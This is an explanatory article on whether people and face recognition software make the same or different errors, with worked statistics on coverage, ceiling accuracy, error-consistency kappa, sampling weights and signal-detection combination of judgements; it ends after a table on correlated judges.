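# Complementary and Overlapping Errors in Human-Machine Decisions, with Face Recognition as the Test Case

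## The two extremes and how a face comparison is decided

In many consequential decisions, a person and a piece of software judge the same case, and the institution has to act on one answer. At a border, software compares a traveller's face with a stored photograph and an inspector reviews the result. In a court, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and a judge decides on bail. Researchers study such pairs under the name of human-AI complementarity. Their starting point is that one member of the pair can correct the other's mistake only on a case it gets right itself. To find out whether such cases exist, one has to know which cases each gets wrong, as well as how often each errs.

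Face recognition suits the question well. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, so researchers can score every answer. The software produces a number for each comparison, and people of very different skill, from students to forensic specialists, can do the same task on the same images. Mistakes can also do serious harm. In January 2020, police wrongfully arrested Robert Julian-Borchak Williams because of a false match by face recognition software, the first documented case of its kind in the United States.

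### Perfect complementarity and total error overlap

Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, describe two extremes for a human-machine pair. In the ideal one, perfect complementarity, the person easily handles the cases that challenge the machine. In the worst one, total overlap, the person also errs on cases that are "difficult or uncertain" for the machine. They expect real applications to fall somewhere in between, and they place face recognition there too.

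The two extremes can be defined exactly using sets of errors. In a collection of cases with known answers, let M be the set that the machine gets wrong and H the set that the person gets wrong. Perfect complementarity means that M and H have no case in common. Total error overlap means that every error of the more accurate judge is also an error of the other. If the machine is more accurate, M lies wholly inside H, and the person makes further errors. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, suspected something close to this in earlier experiments where people worked with much stronger software and the team did worse than the software alone. The person's errors may have included all of the machine's, leaving the person little chance of spotting a machine mistake.

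The phrase "difficult or uncertain" covers more cases than M, since software can be unsure and still right. Suppose a program is unsure about 80 cases, gets 30 of them wrong, and makes no other errors. The person gets all 30 of those right but errs on 20 of the remaining 50. The two sets of errors do not overlap, but under the looser wording the pair has some overlap, because the person errs on a quarter of the cases the program is unsure about.

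The error sets determine the best result the pair could achieve, but they can't be identified until the true answers are known. The software's uncertainty is visible when the decision is made, so an institution can act on it, for instance by sending all 80 doubtful cases to the person. In this example, that would correct 30 wrong answers and make 20 correct answers wrong. However, a description based on uncertain cases leaves out the errors the software makes confidently.

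### Ceiling accuracy

Suppose a machine and a person separately judge the same 1,000 cases. The machine gets 50 wrong and the person gets 100 wrong, so their accuracies are 95% and 90%. Given only those accuracies, the number of cases both get wrong could be anywhere from 0 to 50.

| Shared errors | Both right | Only the person right | Only the machine right | Neither right | Coverage | Ceiling accuracy |
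|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complementarity) | 850 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 (independent errors) | 855 | 45 | 95 | 5 | 90% | 99.5% |
| 50 (total error overlap) | 900 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 95% |

Coverage is the share of the machine's errors that the person, judging independently, gets right. Ceiling accuracy is the accuracy the pair would reach if someone picked the right answer whenever at least one judge had it.

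The middle row assumes that the person is equally likely to err whether or not the machine has erred. The person errs on 10% of all cases, and so on 10% of the machine's 50 errors, which is 5. Independence is therefore much closer to the good extreme than to the bad one. A weaker partner can still be worth having, as Bansal and colleagues note in passing. This person makes twice as many mistakes as the machine but is right on 45 of the machine's 50 errors.

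Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give the general formula. Ω is the share of cases on which only the person is right, and R is the share on which only the machine is right. An imaginary "oracle" that picks the right answer whenever the person or the machine has it gains Ω over the machine, because it fixes exactly the machine errors that the person avoids, and likewise gains R over the person. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of Ω and R. In the middle row Ω is 4.5% and R is 9.5%, so choosing between the two answers can add at most 4.5 percentage points to the machine's 95%.

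Real pairs tend to share more errors than they would if their errors were independent. Shi and colleagues collected human and machine answers to 3,957 questions of the kind that arise when people check the behaviour of AI systems, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on about 13% of the questions, for a ceiling near 87%. In fact, both failed on 22%, and the ceiling was 78.0%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 952 questions about knowledge, long texts and deception. The person and the machine were both right on 390, only the machine on 266, only the person on 85, and neither on 211. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about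 148.

Two judges who never learn each other's answer can still make the same errors, because they look at the same case and a dark or blurred photograph is hard for both of them. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) assume as their baseline that the two judgements are independent given the truth of the case, but they acknowledge that many real deployments may not meet this condition. Keeping the judges apart removes the shared errors caused by one answer influencing the other, but not those caused by the difficulty of the case.

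### Complementary errors and complementary team performance

A ceiling is calculated from two lists of answers and does not show which answer to take. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, a 2026 paper comparing language models with senior experts, reports the same quantity as an "either-correct upper bound" and notes that it does not specify a usable rule for routing cases. Two judges can therefore have complementary errors without achieving complementary team performance, which requires the pair to perform better together than either member does alone.

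Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity as a yes-or-no condition. The team achieves it if its loss, meaning its total error by whatever measure suits the task, is lower than both the person's and the machine's on the same cases. Campagner and colleagues split the condition into two inequalities, which they jointly call synergy. The final decision has to be right more often than the machine and more often than the person.

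In the middle row of the table, the judges agree on 860 cases, of which 855 are right, and disagree on 140. If the institution settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, it gets about 70 of those right and ends with about 925 correct answers out of 1,000. That is better than the person's 900 but worse than the machine's 950, and well below the ceiling of 995. To beat the machine, the institution has to adopt the person's answer more times among the 45 disagreements where the person is right than among the 95 where the machine is right.

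It appears to be common for a pair to perform between its two members like this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes human augmentation, where the pair outperforms the person alone, from synergy, where the pair outperforms both members. It cites a preregistered 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but significantly worse than the better of the two members. This average does not show that the errors overlapped in those experiments, since a pair whose errors seldom overlap can still do worse than its better member, for instance by trusting the wrong member when they disagree.

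Complementary team performance is a limited goal because it is relative. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a poor judge and an inaccurate program can meet the standard just by making fewer errors together than either makes alone. The standard also ignores the size of the gain and the time and attention the gain requires. In the 1,000 cases, a pair that gets 951 right meets it, and so does a pair that gets 995 right.

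The ceiling applies only if the final answer is one that at least one judge gave. Under the rule that Campagner and colleagues call Agreement, when the person and the machine give the same answer, that answer stands, even if it is wrong. Most simple ways of combining two yes-or-no answers follow this rule. A person who talks a case through or looks again could in principle overturn a shared answer, but a workflow that reviews only disagreements will never correct a shared error.

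### How software compares two faces

The basic task in face recognition is to decide whether two images show the same person. People are very good at this with faces they know and poor at it with strangers' faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) puts the usual error rate for unfamiliar faces above 10%.

Face recognition software uses a neural network to turn each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The network has learned to produce similar embeddings for images of the same person. The software then measures the distance between the two embeddings and converts it into a similarity score, with shorter distances giving higher scores. It declares a match if the score passes a threshold set by the operator. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also calibrated their scores, adjusting them to behave like probabilities, so a score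 close to 0.5 means that a match and a non-match are about equally likely.

A false positive is a decision that two different people are the same person, and a false negative is a decision that two images of one person show different people. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. For example, if two strangers score 0.55 and two photographs of one woman score 0.58, a program with a threshold of 0.5 matches both pairs, which is wrong for the strangers. At 0.6 it rejects both pairs, which is wrong for the woman.

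Neither a high nor a low threshold is right for every use. A company that controls access to its offices may want a high threshold, because letting in an intruder is worse than asking an employee to try again. Other users care more about not missing a true match.

The set M changes whenever the operator moves the threshold, so the overlap of errors can change too. A reviewer who is good at telling strangers apart but often fails to recognise one face across two photographs (as the crowd workers in the 2025 study tended to) can correct the program's mistake at 0.5 but may well share its mistake at 0.6. An overlap figure therefore describes one person or group, one program and one threshold.

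Researchers often measure skill with the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen same-person pair as more alike than a randomly chosen different-person pair. If two same-person pairs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two different-person pairs score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible comparisons come out in the right order (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUC is 0.75. A judge who guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

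AUC works for people too, if they answer on a scale. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) used a scale from 1 (sure that the images show the same person) to 5 (sure that they show different people). An AUC summarises a whole test in one number, so two judges with the same AUC may fail on the same pairs or on entirely different ones.

Verification compares one face with one other, as a passport gate does to check a traveler's claimed identity. In a search, the software compares one face with every face in a database and returns a candidate list of the most similar ones. A person may then pick a match from the list or reject all the candidates. Police use searches when they have an image of an unknown suspect, and one such search produced the false match that led to Williams's arrest.

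### The people who judge faces

Human judges differ in ability and in how much resemblance they require before they say "same person". Psychologists treat that requirement as an internal threshold, much like the software's. Howard and colleagues describe super-recognizers, people with an exceptional natural ability with faces, as more sensitive to facial similarity than the general population. On hard comparisons, super-recognizers also set a higher threshold, so they are more inclined to answer "different people".

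Forensic facial examiners are professionals who compare faces for investigations. They often work in teams and may have weeks or months for a case, while a border officer or a security guard has seconds or minutes. Many studies use students or untrained crowd workers recruited online. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues paid their crowd workers £0.70 to judge ten pairs, which took about five minutes.

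Results from one of these groups need checking before they are applied to another, and "the person" in a study is often several people. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues averaged the answers of three crowd workers for each pair of images and counted a human error only when the average was wrong. Whether a study scores combined or individual answers changes the set H, sometimes by a lot. In the data of Xu and colleagues, the majority answer was right on 49.9% of the questions, while the same participants' individual answers were right 43.5% of the time.

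## How to measure the overlap of errors

Every measure of overlap starts from a list that records, for each case, whether each judge was right. Making this list takes more care than the arithmetic that follows, because a mistake in it can create false shared errors or hide real ones.

### Collecting the answers

Both judges must see exactly the same cases, because accuracy figures from different sets of photographs give no information about overlap, however similar the sets are. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which introduced the measure that most of this literature now uses, requires identical cases. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend a test on which neither judge is always right or merely guessing. The order of the cases can differ between judges, and it should differ between human participants because people tire and make more mistakes late in a session. If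 everyone saw the same pairs last, they would share errors caused by fatigue rather than by the faces.

The judges must also answer separately, so the person should record an answer before the software's result appears.

The analyst has to decide in advance what counts as "the machine". Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues tested two programs and, for most of their analysis, counted a machine error whenever at least one of them was wrong. By that rule the machine was right on 93.4% of the pairs, while the programs individually were right on 95.8% and 95.1%. The error overlap measured for the combined machine can differ a good deal from the overlap for either program.

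Finally, the labels used for scoring have to be correct. Large collections of face photographs contain mistakes, and *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) corrected flaws in two widely used test sets before comparing people with software. Wrong labels especially distort a study of overlap, because when two judges both answer a mislabelled pair correctly, the scoring records a shared error. Two judges who each err independently on 5% of 5,000 pairs will share about 12 errors, and ten mislabelled pairs that both answer correctly would nearly double that count.

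### The four-cell table

Each case now falls into one of four cells. S, for shared, is the number of cases that both judges get wrong. X is the number that only the first gets wrong, Y the number that only the second gets wrong, and Z the number that both get right. The total, n, is S + X + Y + Z.

The two programs in the face study, IR50 and LightCNN, make a good worked example because both judged every pair, whereas people judged only some. Of 5,460 pairs, IR50 got 231 wrong and LightCNN got 269 wrong, including 137 pairs that both got wrong. The formulas work for any two judges, so here IR50 takes the machine's place and LightCNN takes the person's. Then S is 137, X is 231 − 137 = 94, Y is 269 − 137 = 132, and Z is the remaining 5,097.

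Coverage, the share of the first judge's errors that the second gets right, is

coverage = X / (S + X)

LightCNN's coverage of IR50 is 94/231, or 41%, and IR50's coverage of LightCNN is 132/269, or 49%. Because coverage depends on direction, a report of it should state whose errors are in the denominator.

The idea is older than current research on AI. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) models a person using a computer's advice, based partly on the chance that the person is right after rejecting wrong advice. In one example that chance is zero, because the person can solve only problems that the aid also solves. The aid is right 70% of the time. The person accepts 70% of its correct advice, which yields 49 correct answers in 100, and solves most of the problems where they reject correct advice, which yields another 18. The person is therefore right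 67% of the time, slightly less than if they always followed the aid. The paper also warns against designing decision aids to imitate human experts, since imitation makes the two more likely to succeed on the same problems.

### The overlap expected by chance

The number of shared errors to expect from two independent judges is

expected shared errors = (S + X) × (S + Y) / n

If the two programs' errors were independent, they would share 231 × 269 / 5,460, or about 11. They shared 137, twelve times as many. Independence would also put LightCNN's coverage of IR50's errors, the share of them it gets right, at about 95%, the same as its accuracy on all pairs. Its actual coverage was 41%.

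The correlation of errors (statisticians call it phi) expresses the same departure on a scale where 0 means independence:

correlation = (S × Z − X × Y) / √[(S + X)(Y + Z)(S + Y)(X + Z)]

The numerator compares the cases on which both judges succeed or both fail with those on which only one fails. For IR50 and LightCNN, the correlation is 0.53.

A simpler measure, the share of cases on which the judges are both right or both wrong, is nearly useless for accurate judges, because most of their agreement comes from both being right and would be there whatever the pattern of their errors. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision software groups visual elements, points out that two independent judges who are each 95% accurate will agree 90.5% of the time. The two programs' agreement on 95.9% of the pairs therefore doesn't show that their errors overlap almost completely.

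### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues corrected for this by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two people classify things alike. Their version, which they named error consistency, ignores what the answers were and uses only whether each was right. The observed agreement is (S + Z)/n. The agreement expected by chance depends on the two accuracies, p₁ and p₂:

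expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the judges are right and wrong on exactly the same cases, 0 if they overlap only as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less than that. IR50 and LightCNN have accuracies of 0.9577 and 0.9507, so their expected agreement is 0.9126. Their observed agreement is 0.9586, so kappa is 0.0460/0.0874, or about 0.53. Observed minus expected agreement equals 2(SZ − XY)/n², and the correlation has the same numerator without the factor of 2. Kappa and the correlation therefore always have the same sign, and they have nearly the same value here because the two accuracies are close.

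Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for the same two programs and describe the agreement as almost perfect. They calculated kappa on the answers, "same person" or "different people", whereas the 0.53 is calculated on whether each answer was right or wrong. The observed agreement is 95.9% in both cases, because with only two possible answers, two judges agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. The kappas differ because they correct for different levels of chance agreement. If half the pairs show one person, two judges who answered at random would agree about half the time, far below 95.9%. But two programs this accurate would have a kappa above 0.8 on the answers even if their errors were completely independent. The 0.92 therefore mostly reflects the programs' accuracy, and the 0.53 is the figure needed to judge whether one could catch the other's mistakes.

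When a question has more than two possible answers, two judges who both fail may pick the same wrong answer or different ones. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports a second measure, misclassification agreement, which records how often two judges give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *ClinEdge* (2026), which tested seven medical AI systems on 32 hard cases, shows why this matters. Pairs of systems agreed on whether a case was passed or failed 74.4% of the time, against 66.8% expected from independent failures, which works out to a kappa of only about 0.23. Yet on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority of the systems chose the same wrong option. When two judges give different wrong answers, their disagreement may prompt someone to look again, but a shared wrong answer gives no such warning. In a yes-or-no comparison of two faces,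 judges who are both wrong always give the same answer, whereas in a database search they can pick different wrong faces from the candidate list.

### A separate table for each kind of error

Judges may overlap on false negatives but not on false positives, or the reverse, and a single table combining both types of error doesn't show this. The face study reports its counts by type of error, so we can split the table if we assume that half of the 5,460 pairs show the same person, which is consistent with the published 0.92.

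| Pairs | Both wrong (S) | Only IR50 wrong (X) | Only LightCNN wrong (Y) | Both right (Z) | Shared errors expected by chance | Coverage of IR50's errors | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 137 | 94 | 132 | 5,097 | 11 | 41% | 0.53 |
| Same person (false negatives) | 104 | 56 | 77 | 2,493 | 11 | 35% | 0.58 |
| Different people (false positives) | 33 | 38 | 55 | 2,604 | 2 | 54% | 0.40 |

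The programs share more of their false negatives than of their false positives. LightCNN avoids 54% of IR50's false positives but only 35% of its false negatives, so it is more useful as a second opinion for catching wrongly matched strangers. The coverage figures use only the errors, so unlike the kappas and the "both right" counts, they don't depend on the assumption about how the pairs divide.

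The same reasoning applies to differences in difficulty. Suppose two judges each err on 1% of 500 easy pairs and 20% of 500 hard pairs, with independent errors within each group. They will share about 20 errors, almost all on hard pairs. Pooling the pairs gives an expected overlap of only about 11, because the calculation spreads each judge's 105 errors evenly over all 1,000 pairs. Kappa is about 0.10 for the pooled table but 0 within each group, so a positive kappa may mean only that some photographs are harder than others. The judges still share those errors, but an institution that can sort its cases by difficulty should make a table for each level, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues do with distorted images.

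### Kappa on errors alone

The face study also reports a kappa of −0.29 for the two programs on the 363 pairs where at least one of them erred. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues interpret this as "great disagreement" between the programs on these pairs.

The sign is negative because of how the cases were selected. Dropping every pair that both programs got right sets Z to zero, so the numerator SZ − XY becomes −XY, which is negative whenever each program made at least one error that the other did not. No two judges could score above zero on such a set, however many errors they shared.

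The published counts reproduce the figure. The programs gave the same answer on 137 of the 363 pairs (37.7%), and both were wrong on all 137. Each program answered "same person" on about 40% of the pairs and "different people" on about 60%, so chance agreement is 51.9%. Kappa is then (0.377 − 0.519)/(1 − 0.519), or −0.29. Calculating kappa from whether each answer was right or wrong, which measures error consistency, gives −0.43 for the same pairs.

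When kappa is computed only over pairs with at least one error, it can be strongly negative even if the errors are independent. A negative value here therefore does not have its usual meaning, that the judges tend to err on different cases. If the programs had made their 231 and 269 errors independently and shared only 11, kappa would have been close to 0 over all 5,460 pairs but about −0.94 over the pairs with at least one error. The observed −0.43 is much higher, which indicates that the programs shared many errors, consistent with the kappa of 0.53 from the full table.

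An institution that reviews only the comparisons that went wrong, such as a file of known misidentifications, will find many in which the officer and the software disagreed, and can easily mistake this for evidence that the two complement each other well. The file can still be used to calculate coverage if it includes every error the software made or a random sample of them, but calculating kappa also requires the comparisons that went right.

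### Sampling the easy cases

Machines get many cases right, and people's time costs money, so Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues showed their participants all 363 pairs with a machine error but only a random 180 of the 5,097 pairs that both programs got right. These 180 included 90 pairs of the same person and 90 of different people.

This design is efficient, but the raw totals are misleading because machine errors make up 67% of the pairs that people saw and only 7% of the full set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people err on 109 of the 363 pairs the machine got wrong and 9 of the 180 it got right. Their raw error rate is 118/543, or 22%. Each sampled pair that the machine got right stands for about 28 pairs in the full set (5,097/180), so the 9 errors stand for about 255. The estimate for the full set is therefore 109 + 255 = 364 errors in 5,460 pairs, or 6.7%, about the same as the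 machine's rate. Without the weighting, people would appear more than three times as error-prone as the machine. Weighting also raises kappa from 0.19 to 0.25. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues applied the factor of 28 when they measured agreement among their participants.

Weighting makes the estimate more sensitive to chance, because one extra human error on an easy pair adds 28 errors to it.

The problem is worst when the sample contains no errors at all. People in the face study made none on the 90 easy pairs that showed different people, so the weighted estimate is 28 × 0, or 0, though the true rate may be higher. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, gives an upper limit. If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is between 0 and 3/n. This is because, if the rate were p, the chance of seeing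 no events would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 90 pairs the limit is 3.3%. A higher confidence level may be appropriate where a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that allows for one. At 99% confidence the limit for 90 pairs is 5.0%.

About 2,604 of the different-person pairs were easy, so even at an error rate of 3.3%, people could have made up to 87 errors on them. They also erred on 6 of the 126 different-person pairs that at least one program got wrong. Their total over all different-person pairs could therefore be anywhere from 6 to about 93, compared with the machine's 126. At the low end, people make about one-twentieth as many errors as the machine. At the high end, they make only about a quarter fewer, and having them re-judge every pair would add about 87 false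 positives while removing 120.

Copying the sampled pairs 28 times doesn't lower the limit, because the evidence still comes from 90 pairs. The copies produce 2,520 error-free rows, and applying the rule to them would wrongly give a limit of 0.12%. The only way to lower the limit is to show people more of the easy cases. With 600 error-free pairs, the limit falls to 0.5%, or about 13 possible errors instead of 87.

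### Limits on kappa when accuracies differ

Kappa removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and Geirhos and colleagues describe it as "disentangled from accuracy". Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that accuracy still limits kappa. If one judge errs more often than the other, some of its errors must fall on cases the other gets right, so kappa can't reach 1. Its maximum falls as the gap between their accuracies widens.

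For the machine and the person from the first section, who are 95% and 90% accurate on 1,000 cases, error overlap kappa can only range from −0.07 with perfect complementarity to 0.64 with total overlap. Independent errors give 0. The best possible score for this pair is therefore just below zero, not near −1, and 0.64 is the worst, although it might look like a middling overlap. If the person errs on 30% of cases instead, total overlap gives a kappa of 0.22. Coverage is 0% in both examples of total overlap, as it should be.

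For IR50 and LightCNN, the accuracies are so close that the limits are −0.05 and 0.92, and 0.53 is a fair description of their overlap. The limits matter more when comparing people with software. In one experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people averaged 75% accuracy at recognising objects from black silhouettes, and the software averaged 54%. At those averages, a person and a program can score at most 0.56 together, while two people at 75% can reach 1. Part of the finding that people err more like each other than like software therefore comes from the measure itself. Klein and colleagues raise this objection, but after re-analysing a later, larger data set from Geirhos's group, they still conclude that people are more consistent with one another than with the software.

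Klein and colleagues also interpret kappa by supposing that the second judge copies the first judge's result, right or wrong, on some share of the cases and judges the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals that share. Otherwise, kappa is the share multiplied by a factor for the mismatch in accuracy. By this calculation, LightCNN's results look as if it had copied IR50's on 57% of the pairs, and IR50's look as if it had copied LightCNN's on 49%. Neither program copied the other, but the same company released the photographs on which both were trained, and a common training set is one plausible source of common mistakes.

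Kappa cannot measure the overlap of errors when either judge makes none. If only one judge is perfect, kappa is 0 however many errors the other makes, and if both are perfect, it is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Easy tests come close to these cases. Xu, Dickens and colleagues warn that the alignment of errors on clear images may look high just because there are few errors to compare.

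### How many cases a study needs

Kappa depends on which cases the judges miss, so when errors are rare, a few cases can change it a lot. Klein and colleagues measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They randomly draw the same number of cases as in the original study, with replacement, recalculate kappa, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval is still about 0.2 wide at 400 cases, and it is wider for judges who are almost always right or almost always wrong. When the sample is small and accuracy is high, the kappa values also tend to be too low, because some of the redrawn samples contain no errors by one judge and give a kappa of 0.

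They found that this uncertainty undermines many published rankings. When they recalculated scores for how closely the errors of 52 image recognition models matched people's, every model's uncertainty interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The original study had reported the scores without intervals.

The face study has far more than 400 cases, but errors are rare in it. A standard large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.47 to 0.58 around the kappa of 0.53. For false positives alone, where only 126 pairs contain an error, the interval around the kappa of 0.40 is about 0.30 to 0.50. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula requires independent observations, as *Metric Hub* (2026) notes for kappa in medical AI. The 5,460 pairs come from photographs of only 600 people, so the same faces recur, and one unusual face can cause several errors.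 Resampling people instead of pairs would allow for that.

People also vary. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports kappas from 0.15 to 0.81 between members of a ten-person panel, with an average of 0.49. A study that pairs the software with one volunteer measures the overlap for that volunteer only, and another volunteer's errors may overlap with the software's far more or far less.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases per judge and a test on which accuracy is around 75%, and no higher than 90%. This advice suits laboratories that want to compare how two systems see, but it is awkward for an institution, which can lower accuracy only by choosing harder photographs than its officers normally handle. Errors may overlap differently on those photographs than they do at the border. *Metric Hub* advises reporting the raw agreement and a confidence interval beside kappa, and adding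 other measures when one outcome is much rarer than the other. Coverage is the obvious addition here, because the institution wants to know whether its people would catch the software's mistakes.

The precision of a coverage estimate depends on the number of errors the software makes and hardly at all on the number of cases. LightCNN's 41% coverage of IR50's 231 errors has a confidence interval of about 34% to 47%. A program that errs once in 1,000 comparisons would need about 231,000 comparisons to produce as many errors. Software can run that many overnight, and people then need to judge only the 231 it got wrong, plus enough of the ones it got right that they can't guess which are which.

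## How much a given overlap lets the pair gain

In the 1,000-case example, the machine is 95% accurate and the person is 90% accurate. Under perfect complementarity, they disagree on 150 cases, and the machine is right on 100 of those. An institution that always follows the machine is 95% accurate. One that tosses a coin over each disagreement gets about 75 of the 150 right, which makes it about 92.5% accurate overall. To reach the ceiling of 100%, an institution would have to know whether the machine or the person is right in each of the 150 cases, and it can't tell that from their answers alone.

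The coin toss gives 92.5% at every level of overlap. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, show that any such rule, which ignores how confident the judges are, gives the average of their two accuracies. Overlap matters only when the institution can pick the right judge more often than chance would. The table shows how much better than chance it has to be.

| Shared errors | Disagreements | Share it must settle correctly to match the machine | Accuracy if it settles 80% correctly |
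|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complementarity) | 150 | 67% | 97.0% |
| 5 (independent errors) | 140 | 68% | 96.7% |
| 25 | 100 | 75% | 95.5% |
| 50 (total error overlap) | 50 | 100% | 94.0% |

Low overlap gives the person more of the machine's errors to correct, and it lowers the share of disagreements the pair must settle correctly to beat the machine alone. But a pair with no shared errors that settles only 60% of its disagreements correctly reaches 94% accuracy, which is below the machine's own. So the pair needs some signal of who is right, such as a similarity score far from the threshold, the person's confidence rating, or a record of which judge does better on blurred photographs.

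### What a second opinion is worth

A second opinion has value only if at least one of the answers it might give would change the decision. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, starting from a loss, a number for how bad each kind of error is. The value of a signal is how much the expected loss falls when someone uses the signal as well as possible. The value of a second signal is the value of both together minus the value of the first.

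Suppose half of the 1,000 cases are same-person pairs and each judge's errors divide evenly between false positives and false negatives. Under perfect complementarity, the machine says "same" and the person says "different" on 75 pairs. Of these, 25 are false positives by the machine and 50 are false negatives by the person, so the machine is right two times in three. It is also right two times in three when it says "different" and the person says "same". If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the person's yes or no therefore never changes the decision, even though the person is right on every case the machine gets wrong.

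Unequal costs can give the same answers value. Declaring a match makes sense only if the probability of a match exceeds

cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a false positive is three times as bad as a false negative, this threshold is 75%. A probability of two in three is below it, so the person's dissent should now block the match. The machine alone makes 25 errors of each kind, for a total harm of 25 × 3 + 25 = 100. An institution that declares a match only when both judges say "same" makes no false positives and 75 false negatives, for a total harm of 75. This rule lowers accuracy from 95% to 92.5% but reduces harm by a quarter.

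Overlap removes this benefit too. Under total error overlap, the double check catches none of the machine's 25 false positives, false negatives rise from 25 to 50, and the cost rises from 100 to 125.

Two opinions can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and a program that each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Because the disease is so rare, one flag raises the probability of illness to only 6.5%, but flags from both raise it to 83.1% if the doctor's and the program's errors are independent. If wrongly treating a patient is as bad as wrongly leaving one untreated, neither opinion has any value alone, because a single flag never justifies treatment. Treating only patients with two flags would avoid about 390 wrong decisions per million patients, compared with treating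 nobody.

The 83.1% holds only if the doctor and the program rarely flag the same healthy patients. If the doctor flags half of the healthy patients whom the program wrongly flags, instead of 1% of them, the probability of illness after two flags is only 8.9%, even if the doctor's overall error rates stay the same. Similarly, in a face search, agreement between two judges gives an investigator much weaker evidence of a match if the same look-alikes tend to mislead both.

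Standalone accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a program will add to a particular person, as Amin and colleagues stress. A new version may improve only on cases its user already gets right. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) supports this with data. It measures the decision-relevant information that a model holds but people do not use, and reports that models with more of this information brought larger improvements over people working alone.

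### Combining two graded judgements

Yes-or-no answers leave out much of the evidence about who is right that scores and confidence ratings keep. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, shows how much a pair can gain from graded judgements.

Each judge forms an impression of how alike two faces are, which we can treat as a number. The number is higher on average for same-person pairs than for different-person pairs, and the gap d between the two averages is the judge's ability. Within each kind of pair, the number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If both kinds are equally common and the judge sets the threshold for answering "same person" halfway between the averages, accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An ability of 2 gives an accuracy of 84.1%, and an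 ability of 1.5 gives 77.3%.

The correlation r measures how closely the two judges' impressions vary together. If r is high, two strangers who look misleadingly alike to one judge tend to look alike to the other. Researchers have to calculate r separately for same-person pairs and different-person pairs. If they pooled all the pairs, the impressions of two good judges would correlate simply because both respond to the truth.

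Call the better judge's ability d₁ and the weaker judge's d₂. To find the best way of combining them, split the weaker judge's impression into r times the better judge's impression plus a remainder. The variation in the remainder is unrelated to the better judge's and has a variance of 1 − r². The remainder separates same-person from different-person pairs by d₂ − r·d₁. Squared abilities add up when the pieces of evidence are independent, so the ability D of the best combination satisfies

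D² = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²)

which simplifies to

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2·r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

The first version shows the gain directly. The gain is zero when r = d₂/d₁, because the remainder then carries no information about the truth. The best weights are proportional to d₁ − r·d₂ for the better judge and d₂ − r·d₁ for the weaker one. *Signal Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group* (Sorkin and Dai, 1994) applies this kind of analysis to groups of any size.

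Plain averaging gives both judges the same weight, and the ability of the average is (d₁ + d₂)/√(2(1 + r)). It beats the better judge only if

d₂/d₁ > √(2(1 + r)) − 1

If the two judges' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), the weaker judge needs at least 41% of the better judge's ability for their averaged judgments to beat the better judge alone. This minimum rises to 61% at r = 0.3 and 87% at r = 0.75. Research on face recognition has found a similar limit on how far apart the two judges' accuracies can be.

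For judges with abilities of 2 and 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, and the better judge alone is right 84.1% of the time.

| Correlation r | Ceiling accuracy | Best combination | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 89.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 86.6% | 86.1% |
| 0.75 | 88.9% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
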